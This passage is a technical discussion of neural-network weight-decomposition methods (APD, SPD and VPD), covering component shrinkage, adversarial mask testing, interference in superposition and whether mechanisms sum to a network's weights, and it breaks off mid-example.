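The directions are almost perfect, but the lengths are 7 to 11% short. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues give APD's ratio as about 0.9 for both networks and report ratios for SPD that are all close to 1. The agreement between 0.893 and the 0.9 in the one-weight example is a coincidence, since $\lambda = 0.2$ was an arbitrary choice.

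Where did the missing weight go? Braun and colleagues also observe that the components add up to $W$, so it has to be in other components. We can estimate how much there is. If the averages held for every column, the part of a column outside its best component would have a relative length of

$$\sqrt{1 + 0.893^2 - 2 \times 0.893 \times 0.998} \approx 0.12$$

in the smaller network, and about 0.11 in the larger one. This is arithmetic, though, and it doesn't identify the components that hold the weight. Neither paper traces it to particular ones.

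Bushnaq and colleagues argue in the SPD paper that if components with the right direction are too short, they can't add up to the original weights, so other components have to compensate, which puts the faithfulness and simplicity losses in tension. The one-weight example suggests that this tension exists only while every component is in use. An unused component removes it by making up the missing weight, which leaves the mechanism's own component too short.

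Braun and colleagues suspected that the missing weight is instead in other components that are *used*. Inputs in a narrow layer interfere with each other, which adds noise to the output, and the active components have to reproduce that noise too. The researchers speculate that each component therefore learns small amounts of several mechanisms. The larger of the two networks had about ten spare components but less severe shrinkage. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that spare components cause the shrinkage, although the two runs also differed in their penalties and other settings.

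A second APD experiment provides some evidence about where the missing weight goes, and it also suggests used components. The network computes 100 functions, each active on 1% of inputs, so an input has one active function on average. APD had 130 components and selected 1.28 per input. Braun and colleagues attribute much of the shrinkage to this surplus over one, which spreads a function over several components. When they allowed only one component per input, the error became large for a sizeable minority of the functions, and it was largest for those on which APD normally activated more components. Lowering the number selected from 1.28 to 1 reduced the problem but left more components that each computed two functions. So at least part of the missing weight was in components that APD activated together with the main one.

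SPD, by comparison, has no simplicity penalty on the weights. With $\lambda = 0$, the one-weight loss has its only minimum at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so an unused component has no remaining error to absorb. Results from the five-input network are consistent with this. SPD started with 20 subcomponents for five columns; five of them learned the columns, and the other 15 ended up with negligible size. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the absence of shrinkage to the missing penalty, since SPD's importance penalty depends on the probability that a subcomponent has to stay on, not on its size. But SPD also runs idle subcomponents at random strengths, so the output loss acts on them directly, and the comparison can't separate the two causes. It does show that spare components needn't fill up with weight, because they need a persistent error to absorb.

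### Weight that ended up in the wrong component

Two further reports come closer to catching absorption in the act.

The first is another APD experiment, on a network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. The network computes four functions of one variable, each with its own ten neurons, and four control inputs switch the functions on and off. Because the weights were set by hand, we know which function each one belongs to. APD mostly recovered the four groups. But two components lacked their output weights in one of the two layers, and these weights seemed to have been "absorbed into other parameter components". Some components also contained weights that are zero in the target network, which must cancel for the components to sum to the target.

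This is direct but weak evidence of misplaced weight. It comes from one run that the researchers call cherry-picked, on a network where small changes in settings made APD diverge. There were only four components for four functions, so the components that absorbed the misplaced weight were in use. Braun and colleagues offer two possible causes, the general difficulty of training APD on handwritten weights and a simplicity penalty that may be too large for a weight that is alone in its layer.

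The second report concerns components that really are idle. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. These sentences need only a tiny part of the model, so most of the subcomponents are unused. Christensen and Smith report that training writes new mechanisms into the unused subcomponents. It often kept more subcomponents than necessary active in the last layer, so that the other layers could be almost empty. A few rank-one subcomponents in the last layer can write the word "golf" directly into the output, however the original model computes it.

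The faithfulness loss doesn't prevent this, even though the same paper describes the sum as a restriction on alternative factorisations. Suppose the last layer acquires a new piece $N$ that the original weights don't contain. The pieces can still sum to the original weights if the others together contribute a cancelling $-N$, and almost all of those others are inactive on both sentences. Christensen and Smith observed the new mechanisms but did not measure the compensating $-N$, which is deduced from the constraint.

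To address this, they changed the output loss. In each test run, they replaced only a random selection of layers with the masked subcomponents and kept the original weights everywhere else. When the last layer keeps its original weights, a shortcut there is useless, and the nearly empty layers before it have to produce the input that the original last layer needs. They gave these partial losses a coefficient of 10, compared with 0.1 for the losses computed with all layers replaced at once. They also expect the problem to shrink with more data, because a shortcut for golf would produce large errors on other sentences.

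There is direct evidence that training can put weight in the wrong component and can write new mechanisms into idle components. The claim that idle components take up the faithfulness error left by shrunken mechanisms is inferred from the gradient and the one-weight example. Testing it would require recording the faithfulness error and each idle component's size throughout a training run.

### VPD's remainder

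VPD puts the leftover weights in an explicit remainder $\Delta^l$, so the sum is exact throughout training, even at the first step, when the subcomponents are still random. An exact sum therefore can't be evidence that the trained subcomponents are mechanisms. The size of the remainder and how removing it changes the output do provide some information.

Bushnaq and colleagues fix the remainder's causal importance at 0. Otherwise, training could shrink every subcomponent to nothing and leave the original network intact in their language model's 24 remainders, which would always be on. The importance penalty would then count 24 remainders at each position in the text instead of up to 205 subcomponents, the average number that now have a non-zero importance.

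The remainder also gets a mask between 0 and 1 in the test runs, random or adversarial, like any subcomponent of importance 0. If it always stayed on, the used subcomponents could rely on it to fill their gaps. Leaving it out every time would be a mistake too, for a less obvious reason. Consider another constructed example, a network that computes

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

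with two neurons, whose incoming weights are $(1,-1)$ and whose outgoing weights are also $(1,-1)$. Swap the neurons, so that both sets of weights become $(-1,1)$, and the output is still $x$. Now let the subcomponents describe the swapped network. Both remainders are $(2,-2)$. Without them the output is correct, and with both at full strength we get the original network back, which is also correct. With both at half strength, all the weights are zero and so is the output. With only the first remainder present, the output is $-x$. Testing the remainder at intermediate strengths, and separately in each matrix, exposes subcomponents that describe a different network with the same behaviour.

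However, masking tests only the outputs on the training data. Weights that don't affect those outputs could stay in the remainder at any size, and VPD would never decompose them. The squared penalty counters this by pushing the remainder towards zero, so the subcomponents alone have to come close to the original weights.

But an idle ordinary subcomponent can hold the same weight without adding to the loss, as in the lookup-table construction, and the penalty's gradient moves weight there. Since $\Delta^l$ is the error $E$ from before, the penalty pushes $\vec{U}_c$ along $\Delta^l\vec{V}_c$ for every subcomponent, used or not. The test runs don't necessarily counteract this. If a rank-one leftover moves entirely into an empty, idle subcomponent, its masks still come from the full range, so random and adversarial test runs can produce exactly the same networks as before.

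Many subcomponents could take up the gradient, since roughly three quarters of those in the main VPD run ended with practically no importance on any input. That count doesn't measure how much weight they hold. The sum of all subcomponents can nearly match the original weights even if the used ones fall well short of them. A more informative measurement would compare the original matrix with the sum of only the subcomponents that some input needs. Any gap would still need interpreting, because a trained network may contain weights that its data never use, and unused subcomponents should hold those.

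## Requiring that unused components can be removed in any combination

An unused component is harmless if the weight it holds doesn't affect the output, but in the one-weight network it did. All three methods therefore aim for a stricter condition than summing to the network's weights. On any input, removing the unused components in any combination, wholly or in part, should not change the output.

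### The condition in the three papers

In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues start from the lenient test, which removes all the unused components at once, and then give a stricter definition that uses ablation curves. Each component gets a factor $\gamma_c(x,t)$ that starts at 1 and moves steadily, without turning back, to its final value $s_c(x)$, which is 1 for a used component and 0 for an unused one. The output has to stay the same all the way along:

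$$\gamma_c(x,0) = 1, \qquad \gamma_c(x,1) = s_c(x), \qquad f\Big(x, \sum_{c} \gamma_c(x,t)\,P_c\Big) \approx f(x,\theta^*) \ \text{ for all } t \in [0,1].$$

The masks of the used components stay at 1, while those of the unused components fall from 1 to 0, each at its own rate. The condition covers every choice of rates. With two unused components, a curve can pass through any pair of masks on its way from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$, for example $(0.2, 0.9)$. The condition therefore covers every combination of masks from 0 to 1 for the unused components. APD does not train on this condition. Braun and colleagues consider it intractable to check directly and use gradient attributions to estimate whether it roughly holds.

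SPD requires the masked network to match the original for every choice of the numbers $r_c$, and so for every mask between the causal importance $g_c(x)$ and 1.

VPD adds the remainders and gives every position in the text its own masks. For $L$ matrices, $B$ texts of $T$ positions each, and $C$ subcomponents per matrix, the demand is

$$\forall\, r \in [0,1]^{L \times B \times T \times (C+1)}: \quad f\big(x_b, W'(r)\big) \approx f\big(x_b, W\big).$$

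The language model in the VPD paper has 38,936 subcomponents and remainders. On average, only 205 have non-zero importance at a given position, which leaves about 38,700 masks completely free. Even if each free mask is only switched on or off, the number of combinations at a single position has more than 11,000 digits.

On a given input, the important components add up to one point in the space of weight vectors, and all the components together add up to another. The unused components span a box with these two points at opposite corners. Faithfulness requires the sum of all the components to be $\theta^*$, and the lenient test checks the output at the corner where only the important components remain. The any-combination condition requires the right output everywhere in the box.

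### Why cancelling pairs and lookup tables fail

Masking a cancelling pair with $m_1$ and $m_2$ leaves $(m_1 - m_2)D$ in the weights. If both components are unused on an input, $m_1 - m_2$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$. The output must therefore stay the same when we add or subtract $D$ or any fraction of it, so $D$ must be irrelevant on that input.

Otherwise the pair must count as important. Marking only one of the two as important usually isn't enough, because the other's mask can still vary and the difference still ranges over half of the interval. (It is enough if $D$ has an effect in only one direction, as when a ReLU discards the negative side.) Each important component then incurs the importance penalty on every input where the pair matters, while the pair as a whole contributes nothing, so training can lower the loss by shrinking both to zero.

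In the lookup table, only the component $\theta_x$ is important on the data point $x$. The condition lets us switch on the component of some other data point $y$ as well, so the weights $\theta_x + \theta_y$ must also process $x$ correctly. Let $a_x$ and $a_y$ be the activations that enter a matrix $W$ on the two data points. With the rank-one recipe for the table's entries, the combined weights give

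$$(\theta_x + \theta_y)\,a_x = W a_x + \frac{a_y \cdot a_x}{\lVert a_y \rVert^2}\, W a_y .$$

The first term is the right answer. The second is an unwanted share of what the network computes for $y$. With the data points $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ from the miniature table, the share is one half.

The extra term vanishes if $a_x$ and $a_y$ are perpendicular. But the activations in VPD's language model mostly have 768 dimensions, which allow at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so a table with more entries than that must contain some that interfere with each other. Later layers may discard some of the interference, but they would have to do so for every combination of entries. If the activations are all perpendicular, each entry is the part of $W$ that acts on its own direction, which is a reasonable decomposition.

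APD's expert networks fail for a similar reason. On an input from the first task, give all the components except the first expert $P_1$ the same mask $m$. Since everything sums to $\theta^*$, the weights are

$$P_1 + m\,(\theta^* - P_1) = (1-m)\,P_1 + m\,\theta^* .$$

This is a straight line from the expert to the target network. Both ends give the right output, but at $m = \tfrac12$ the network is the average of two networks that may use quite different algorithms, and there's no reason to expect this average to work. Even two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons can average to zero, as the swapped pair of neurons did.

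The condition also prevents shrinkage in the one-weight network. It requires $a + mb$ to equal 1 for every $m$ from 0 to 1, so $b$ must be 0 and $a$ must be 1.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

An explanation of one input is of limited use if it stops being true as soon as we also want to explain another. Bushnaq and colleagues argue in the VPD paper that the any-combination condition is what makes such explanations add up. Suppose the components in $S_1$ are important on $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ on $x_2$. The union $S_1 \cup S_2$ contains all of $S_1$, so it is one of the subsets that must reproduce the output on $x_1$. It also contains all of $S_2$, so the same goes for $x_2$:

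$$f\Big(x_1, \sum_{c \in S_1 \cup S_2} P_c\Big) \approx f(x_1, \theta^*) \quad\text{and}\quad f\Big(x_2, \sum_{c \in S_1 \cup S_2} P_c\Big) \approx f(x_2, \theta^*).$$

The miniature lookup table shows what happens without this condition. In it, $A_1$ is the explanation for the input $(1,0)$ and $B_1$ is the explanation for $(1,1)$, and each gives the right output on its own input. But the two explanations can't be combined, because $A_1 + B_1$ turns $(1,0)$ into $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(1,1)$ into $(2,1)$.

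In principle, one could keep merging explanations, first for a narrow kind of text, such as sentences with brackets to close, then for broader kinds, until they cover everything the network does. The result would be the sum of all the components that at least one input needs, and this sum would have to give the right outputs on all the data. If it still differed from the original weights, the outputs on those data would not depend on the difference.

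This is exactly true only if the condition is met exactly. In practice, each explanation has a small error, and merging thousands of explanations switches on many components at once, so the errors may add up. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for this, or how robust it would need to be.

### Why random masks are a weak test

Nobody can run a network with every combination of masks, so SPD draws one set at random at each training step. Bushnaq and colleagues reason in the SPD paper that the random loss approaches the full condition as the number of draws grows. If the average error over random masks were exactly zero, the error would be zero for every combination, because the output changes continuously with the masks. But the average is never exactly zero, and even when it is small, some combinations can have a very large error.

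Cancelling pairs show by how much. Suppose an input has $n$ unused pairs, each of which can change the output by $D$, and suppose the changes simply add up. The total error is

$$E = D \sum_{j=1}^{n} (m_j - m_j').$$

A mask drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has variance $\tfrac1{12}$, so the difference between two independent masks has variance $\tfrac16$. The average difference is zero and the pairs are independent, so the mean squared error is $nD^2/6$. In the worst case, all the masks $m_j$ are 1 and all the $m_j'$ are 0, so the error is $nD$. Its square, $n^2D^2$, is $6n$ times the mean squared error for random masks.

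With 100 pairs and $D = 0.01$, the mean squared error under random masks is about 0.0017, while the worst case is 1. Sampling more masks hardly helps find the worst case, because the typical error is about 0.04 and even half of the worst case is twelve standard deviations away.

Training can also exploit the gap. If we divide a given amount of cancellation among more pairs, the random loss falls while the worst case stays where it was:

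| Pairs | Effect of each | Mean squared error, random masks | Squared error, worst masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.017 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0017 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00017 | 1 |

The extra pairs are unused, so they add nothing to the importance penalty. Random masks therefore work well against a few large cancelling pairs and badly against many small ones. Toy networks have few components, which may be part of why SPD did well on them. Bushnaq and colleagues write in the VPD paper that random masks were enough in many toy settings, but that scaling to language models revealed several pathologies, and that they had underestimated how much the worst case matters.

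### Searching for the worst masks

VPD looks for bad masks by optimisation. It treats the numbers $r_c$ as adjustable, runs the masked network, measures how far its output has moved from the original, and changes each $r_c$ in the direction that makes the distance larger. (For language models, the distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.) After each step it clips the numbers back into the range from 0 to 1. The formal target is

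$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial masks}} = \max_{r}\ \frac1B \sum_{b=1}^{B} D_{\text{KL}}\Big( f(x_b, W),\ f\big(x_b, W'(r)\big) \Big).$$

For the 100 cancelling pairs, the slope of the squared error is $2ED$ with respect to each $m_j$ and $-2ED$ with respect to each $m_j'$. If a random start leaves a small positive error, say 0.04, the slopes push all the masks $m_j$ up and all the masks $m_j'$ down. With steps of 0.1, the search reaches the worst case in at most ten steps, whereas random draws would practically never reach it.

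Once the search has found a damaging set of masks, training can reduce the damage in two ways. The importance network can assign higher importance to some of the components involved, which narrows the range of their masks, or the components themselves can change until the masks no longer do any damage. The first option increases the importance penalty, which pushes training towards the second.

VPD keeps the random masks alongside the adversarial ones, mainly because the random masks stop training from stalling early on. Without them, training might also concentrate on the worst cases at the expense of ordinary ones. In both kinds of test run, VPD masks a random selection of the 24 matrices and leaves the others with their original weights.

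VPD does not train on the most obvious test, which is to multiply each subcomponent by its own importance and check the output. Bushnaq and colleagues monitor the error on this test, but they warn that training on it would bring the error close to zero without capturing any more of the network's computation. The test checks only a single point in the box, and a lookup table would pass it.

The search can miss a combination that violates the condition, because gradient ascent can stop at a local peak or in a flat region where the slopes are zero. Bushnaq and colleagues call their search relatively primitive and suggest directing it toward more promising combinations, such as sums of components that are important on other inputs in the same batch. These are the combinations that matter for merging explanations, so searching them would directly test the most useful consequence of the condition.

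### When the test is too strict

Theories of superposition suggest that even a network's true mechanisms might not meet this requirement. In these theories, a network contains more circuits than neurons, and the circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little interference to the computation. The interference has random signs and mostly averages out, so the network still works.

Suppose each of 10,000 unused circuits adds either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ to some number in the network. The typical size of the total is $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 = 1$. An adversary who removes all the negative contributions and keeps the 5,000 positive ones gets $5{,}000 \times 0.01 = 50$. A network that tolerates noise of about 1 may well not tolerate 50. Under the strict condition, many of these circuits would then count as important on an input that hardly uses them, and we would lose the short explanation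 we wanted.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) finds evidence of such interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, rewritten as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, internal features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output favours the continuation "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, this connection can only make the predictions worse. Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the usual unit for language models' losses), and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07.

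Turner and colleagues also looked for a dividing line between connections that matter and connections that don't. For those from "IN" to the outputs they found none: the effects range over ten orders of magnitude without a gap. If components behave in the same way, "unused" is a matter of degree, and any threshold for it is a choice. (These connections are products of several weight matrices, so they aren't components in the sense of weight decomposition, but Turner and colleagues expect decompositions like APD and VPD to show similar interference.)

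A cancelling pair can be part of how a network actually works. In the same small network, a feature that responds to line breaks receives information about position by two routes, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. If a decomposition separated the two routes, VPD's rule would count both as important wherever removing one of them changed the output, which seems right.

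VPD's rule is also stricter than it needs to be because it tests rank-one subcomponents separately. For example, a rank-two mechanism might have pieces that contribute $+4$ and $-5$ to a neuron. If a single mask $m$ scales the whole mechanism, the neuron receives $-m$ and stays off, but if each piece has its own mask, removing only the second leaves $+4$ and turns the neuron on. Bushnaq and colleagues note that this problem comes from grouping the pieces only after training, and they don't know whether it matters much in practice.

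### Sharing the masks

To deal with interference, they make the adversary use the same masks on many inputs at once. Masks tuned to the interference on one input are useless on others, where the interference has different signs, but masks that expose a real fault in the decomposition do damage on many inputs.

If the signs of the 10,000 circuits are independent from one input to the next, a mask tuned to a single input changes the network's output on that input by about 50. On any other input, the same mask is equivalent to removing 5,000 circuits at random, which changes the output by about 0.7. The root-mean-square change over a batch is 4.5 for 128 inputs and 0.73 for 65,536. The change for the larger batch is barely more than random masks would cause. The 100 cancelling pairs, if they work in the same direction on every input, cause an error of 1 on each input, regardless of batch size.

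So sharing helps, but the batch has to be large, because with 128 inputs noise would still look worse than the real fault. VPD's robustness tests use 128 texts of 512 tokens, or 65,536 positions, although neighbouring positions in a text are hardly independent.

Bushnaq and colleagues also justify the sharing by what people want from a decomposition. Suppose someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing the subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. They would apply one set of masks to everything the model processes from then on. That set is very unlikely to match the interference on a particular text about cooking, and if it did, the edit would damage the model's output only on that text. If the decomposition had a systematic fault, the same edit might damage the output on a large share of unrelated texts.

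The masks that VPD uses in training follow a different scheme from those it uses for evaluation:

| | Training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who shares a mask | Nobody: every place in the batch has its own | All the texts in the batch |
| Starting point | The masks from the previous batch | A fresh start for each batch |
| Search steps per batch | 3 | More, 20 for example |

Each training batch has 64 texts of 512 positions, and each of these 32,768 places has its own adversarial numbers, about 1.3 billion in all. Sharing masks is meant to prevent them from being tuned individually, and these masks are in effect shared over time, because the numbers carry over from one batch to the next. With a learning rate of 0.01 and three updates per batch, a number moves by only about 0.03 before a new text replaces the current one, so an adversarial strategy can build up only if it works on many successive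 texts. This is an inference from the training settings; the VPD paper presents the scheme as a heuristic that takes little compute.

A known weakness of the heuristic is that the decomposition could learn to trap the persistent masks at a local peak, which would keep the adversarial loss low but make it uninformative. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate with fresh masks and a longer search, and they regard the result of this evaluation as the main indicator of mechanistic faithfulness. As a rule of thumb, they keep the number of steps times the step size at about 2, so a smaller step size requires more steps.

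It remains unclear how much damage is acceptable and how long the search for it should run. Bushnaq and colleagues write, "We do not currently have a fully satisfying answer". Explanations no longer combine if the test requires too little robustness, but a test that requires too much rejects short descriptions that most people would accept. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals a user would realistically perform, on the data where the user would perform them. In a footnote, they concede that the unused circuits in the interference example are slightly involved in the computation, so a description that leaves them out is mostly but not completely faithful. They think this loss is usually worth accepting for a much shorter description.

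This is a sensible position, but it changes what a test result means. If a search finds damaging masks, they may reflect a fault or noise, and we can't tell which from the size of the damage.

### What can survive every mask

Even perfect robustness wouldn't settle the matter, because several kinds of wrong component pass the test with any masks at all.

Some pass because the data are too narrow. Suppose the identity matrix only ever receives the input $(1,0)$, and consider the decomposition

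$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&5\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&-5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece produces the right output, and the second does nothing at any strength. But on the input $(0,1)$ the first piece alone gives $(5,0)$. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* describes the same failure in a language model. A decomposition trained on only two prompts reproduced the outputs on both, but removing its subcomponents had heavy side effects on other text. The paper's remedy is to also train on a second stream of ordinary text and penalize the subcomponents for being important there.

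Redundancy is another case. Suppose two copies of a mechanism each contribute 1 to a quantity that the network caps at 1. If we mark one copy as important and the other as unused, the total stays between 1 and 2 however much of the unused copy we remove, so the capped value is always 1. The second copy is treated as irrelevant, though the network relies on it as much as on the first. The same paper notes that nobody has yet addressed this problem for decompositions of a whole model.

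The simplest case needs only one weight. Let the network output the sign of $wx$, with $w = 1$, and split the weight into an active component of 3 and an unused component of $-2$. They add up to 1. With a mask $m$ on the unused component, the weight is

$$3 - 2m, \qquad 0 \le m \le 1,$$

which lies between 1 and 3. It is always positive, so the sign is right on every input and under every mask, and no adversary can find anything wrong. But the active component is three times as large as the weight it is supposed to explain.

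Any other positive number would work in place of 3, with the unused component making up the difference. VPD's loss is the same for all these choices, because the sum is right, the remainder is zero and exactly one component is important. A penalty on the size of active components would favour a very small active component, such as 0.01, and leave 0.99 to the unused one.

The example works because the sign function discards the size of its input. A language model outputs a list of probabilities, which is more sensitive to changes in most of the model's weights. But such networks also have steps that discard size, such as RMSNorm in the VPD paper's model. RMSNorm rescales a list of activations to a standard length, so multiplying the whole list by 3 first makes practically no difference to the result.

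Braun and colleagues' extra term, which matches some of the hidden activations, would catch the sign example, because removing all the unused weight changes the number before the last step from $x$ to $3x$. The term can also make deeper networks easier to train, because the components can match the target network layer by layer.

However, we can't require a match everywhere. In the network with 10,000 unused circuits, the hidden activations include interference from all of them. A description that uses only the important components correctly omits this interference, so its hidden activations will differ slightly from the network's even if its mechanisms are right. Braun and colleagues call the right balance an open problem.

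VPD normally leaves out the term that trains for matching hidden activations, for the same reason. When Bushnaq and colleagues added it in a comparison run, the mean squared error in the hidden activations under random masks was 0.33, against 0.41 in the main run. The main run therefore matches the hidden activations nearly as well without training for it. But we can't tell from either number whether the remaining error reflects harmless interference or a computation that the original network doesn't perform.

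## Whether a network's mechanisms add up to its weights at all

In all the examples so far, a correct set of components existed and the difficulty was finding it. But a network might have distinct mechanisms that don't sum to its weights. A method that requires the components to sum to the weights would then impose a structure the network lacks, and a stricter removal test would only reject every candidate.

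The assumption of weight linearity rules this out. Braun and colleagues call it the "assumption of parameter linearity" in the APD paper. Under this assumption, the components sum to the weights, and removing the unused ones in any combination leaves the output roughly unchanged.

If a network has a unique set of mechanisms, APD and its successors can recover them only if the mechanisms at least approximately satisfy both conditions. Braun and colleagues report that the mechanisms of the toy networks in their paper do, based partly on a random-removal test. They say that whether this holds for larger networks is an empirical question.

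In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network is modular, in the sense that it doesn't use all of its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise there would be no separable parts to find. A network can be modular in this sense even if its mechanisms don't sum to its weights, so that they do is a further assumption.

### Three mechanisms and seven sets of weights

Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. A weak form of mechanistic faithfulness requires only that each way of removing mechanisms correspond to some change in the weights. There must be weights $\theta_{ABC}$ that run all three mechanisms, weights $\theta_{AB}$, $\theta_{AC}$ and $\theta_{BC}$ that each run two, and weights $\theta_A$, $\theta_B$ and $\theta_C$ that each run one. These seven vectors needn't be related to each other.

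Weight linearity also requires three fixed vectors to generate all seven:

$$\theta_{AB} = \theta_A + \theta_B , \qquad \theta_{ABC} = \theta_A + \theta_B + \theta_C , \quad \text{and so on.}$$

If a network's mechanisms add up to its weights, removing mechanism A must subtract the same vector from the weights, whichever other mechanisms are present. With ten mechanisms, sums of ten vectors would have to give the weights for all 1,023 non-empty combinations.

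There is no general reason to expect this, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. Here is a constructed case in which the weak requirement holds and linearity fails. Three inputs feed one hidden neuron, which feeds one output, with no nonlinearity:

$$y = v\,(u_A x_A + u_B x_B + u_C x_C), \qquad u_A = u_B = u_C = v = 1 .$$

Only one input is non-zero at a time, and mechanism A is the route that copies $x_A$ to the output. Every subset of the mechanisms has suitable weights:

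| Mechanisms | $u_A, u_B, u_C$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 0 | 1 |
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the last three rows | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

Summing the mechanisms triples the output, because each mechanism includes its own copy of the weight $v$ and the signal from $x_A$ passes through all three copies.

Could a cleverer choice of weights avoid this? To copy $x_A$ and ignore the rest, the weights for A must be $u_A = s$ and $v = 1/s$ for some non-zero $s$, with the other two at zero. Likewise B needs $u_B = t$ and $v = 1/t$. Adding the two turns the input $x_A = 1$ into

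$$s\left(\frac1s + \frac1t\right) = 1 + \frac{s}{t} ,$$

which is never 1. So no choice works.

Making $v$ a component of its own solves this problem. The four components $u_A$, $u_B$, $u_C$ and $v$ sum to the network, and any combination of the unused ones can be removed. Each input now needs two components, the one that reads it and $v$, which all three routes share. SPD and VPD would look for this split, since they decompose each matrix separately. The problem came only from making each complete route from input to output a separate term in the sum.

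A shared component doesn't always help. Another constructed network averages three gauges with weights $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, and removing a gauge is meant to leave the average of the others. Removing C gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$, so the weight on A rises by $\tfrac16$. If B has already gone, removing C takes $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$ to $(1, 0, 0)$, and the weight on A rises by $\tfrac12$, so no fixed vector can represent the removal of C in both cases. Subtracting $(0, 0, \tfrac13)$ each time makes the network perfectly linear, but only by changing what "removing a gauge" means, since the output is no longer an average.

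Another problem in real networks is that many mechanisms may feed the same ReLU neuron. Suppose the mechanism in use contributes 1 to a neuron, idle mechanisms together contribute $-0.4$, and later layers rely on the resulting 0.6. Removing the idle mechanisms raises the neuron's value to 1. For linearity to hold, the idle contributions must be small or something downstream must filter them out.

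### Circuits that do add up

The main argument for linearity is that people know how to build networks with this property, even networks that perform more computations than they have neurons. Braun and colleagues point to two frameworks for doing this. In *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (January 2024), Dmitry Vaintrob, Jake Mendel and Kaarel Hänni worked out how a network could compute with features in superposition. They and Lawrence Chan then turned its first part into a formal paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which constructs a small network that computes the logical AND of every pair of $m$ features. For 100 features, that is 4,950 pairs.

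In October 2024, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel extended the idea from logic gates to whole small networks in *Circuits in Superposition*. Put roughly, each small circuit $t$ has a weight matrix $w_t$, and a matrix $E_t$ says which directions in the large network stand for that circuit's neurons. The large weight matrix is then

$$W = \sum_t E_t\, w_t\, E_t^\top .$$

Here the circuits sum to the weights by construction. Their directions overlap slightly, so they interfere with one another and add noise to the network's outputs. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.03. Removing an idle circuit removes a little of this noise, which changes the output by roughly the size of its existing error. Braun and colleagues therefore expect the removal condition to hold to within about the size of the noise in the original network's outputs.

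How many circuits fit in a network depends on how many weights they need in total, not how many neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons can hold 100 circuits of width 10 if no two share a neuron. But its matrix has a million weights and each circuit needs only 100, so counting by weights, there might be room for thousands.

In practice it has proved harder. The original error calculation was wrong, and according to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which changes the construction slightly to fix the problem, errors in the first version grow too much over several layers. *Rotations in Superposition* then tested the framework with hand-coded weights, on circuits that each rotate a two-dimensional input when a condition holds. According to the discussion below that post, the framework works where $T(d/D)^2$ stays under 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough for a laptop.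 If $T$ is the number of circuits, $d$ their width and $D$ the width of the large network, the example above could hold fewer than 40 circuits, whereas 100 would fit side by side without superposition. The large network has to be more than 250 times as wide as a circuit before superposition lets it hold more circuits than would fit side by side.

These constructions show that a network can be a sum of more circuits than it has neurons, but not that training produces such networks, because their designers wrote the weights as a sum. *Compressed Computation* (2025) notes that the theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights, most of them zero or negligible, whereas it studies dense circuits in a toy model of the pairwise AND problem. The APD paper's network with 100 functions and 50 neurons at first seemed to be a trained example, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not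 Computation in Superposition* later concluded that it probably isn't one.

Even an exact sum may not determine how finely to divide the network. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a noiseless construction, and Bushnaq and colleagues use a version of it as a test case in the VPD paper. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share their origin or target neurons, so each group's eight matrices add up to another rank-one matrix. We can therefore write the weights as a sum of 64 circuits or of eight groups, and either description needs only one term on any input.

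VPD's importance penalty is the same for both. Its frequency penalty is lower for the 64 circuits, for the same reason that it is lower for the single-use pieces of a lookup table. The choice between the two therefore depends on the frequency penalty, not on the requirement that the components sum to the network's weights.

### When the whole matrix is the right answer

Weight decomposition sometimes returns an entire matrix as a single component, even when that matrix handles many features. This might seem to be caused by the faithfulness loss, which trains the components to sum to the network's weights. If many mechanisms use the same weights, they might sum to more than the network's weights, and the loss would then merge them.

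A small case makes the complaint precise. Let the weights be the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, with no nonlinearity after it, and let the inputs be three unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_2 = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.866\end{pmatrix}, \quad v_3 = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.866\end{pmatrix}.$$

The obvious mechanism for $v_1$ is $v_1 v_1^\top$, which reads that direction and writes it back at full strength. But the three mechanisms of this kind sum to too much:

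$$v_1v_1^\top + v_2v_2^\top + v_3v_3^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

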